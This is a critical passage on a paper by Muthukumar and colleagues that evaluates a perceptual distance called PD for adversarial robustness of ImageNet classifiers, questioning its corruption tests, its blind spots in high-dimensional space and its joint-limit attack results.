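Muthukumar and colleagues compared PD with DreamSim and pixel distances on corruptions such as blur, noise and fog, using 150 combinations of corruption and severity, each applied to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They contrasted these with changes that turn one photograph into another of a different class. A limit on PD or DreamSim could admit most of the corruptions and exclude the changes of class, but a limit on L-infinity could not. PD did this without human similarity judgments. However, the comparison used averages and did not use an optimizer to search for exceptions.

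Such exceptions are likely. In the ImageNet experiments, PD uses 50 images from each of the 999 other classes, which gives 49,950 unsafe directions. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 dimensions, so at least 100,578 are at right angles to every unsafe direction, and any change within them has a PD value of zero, however large. An attacker could look there for a change that people would see as a new object. Nobody appears to have tried this, so it isn't known whether PD misses fewer such changes than DreamSim under attack.

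The paper also tests a joint limit by attacking six robust ImageNet classifiers with L-infinity changes of up to 16/255 and then moving each result inside a PD limit. Adding the PD limit raises the accuracy of the strongest classifier, a large ConvNeXt, from 25% to 32%, and that of XCiT-L12 from 4% to 17%. Muthukumar and colleagues read the higher accuracies as a sign that PD removes unsafe changes. But adding any second limit shrinks the allowed set, so true robust accuracy can only rise or stay the same.

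The PD limit also appears to have been 16/255, about 0.06, rather than the 1 meant to mark a change of class. A limit of 1 would rarely have mattered in this test. For example, against a photograph that differs by 0.3 in every colour value, a change of 16/255 can reach a PD of only about 0.42. The attack ignored the PD limit until the end. An attack that took both limits into account at every step would probably find more failures, and Muthukumar and colleagues invite others to develop such attacks.
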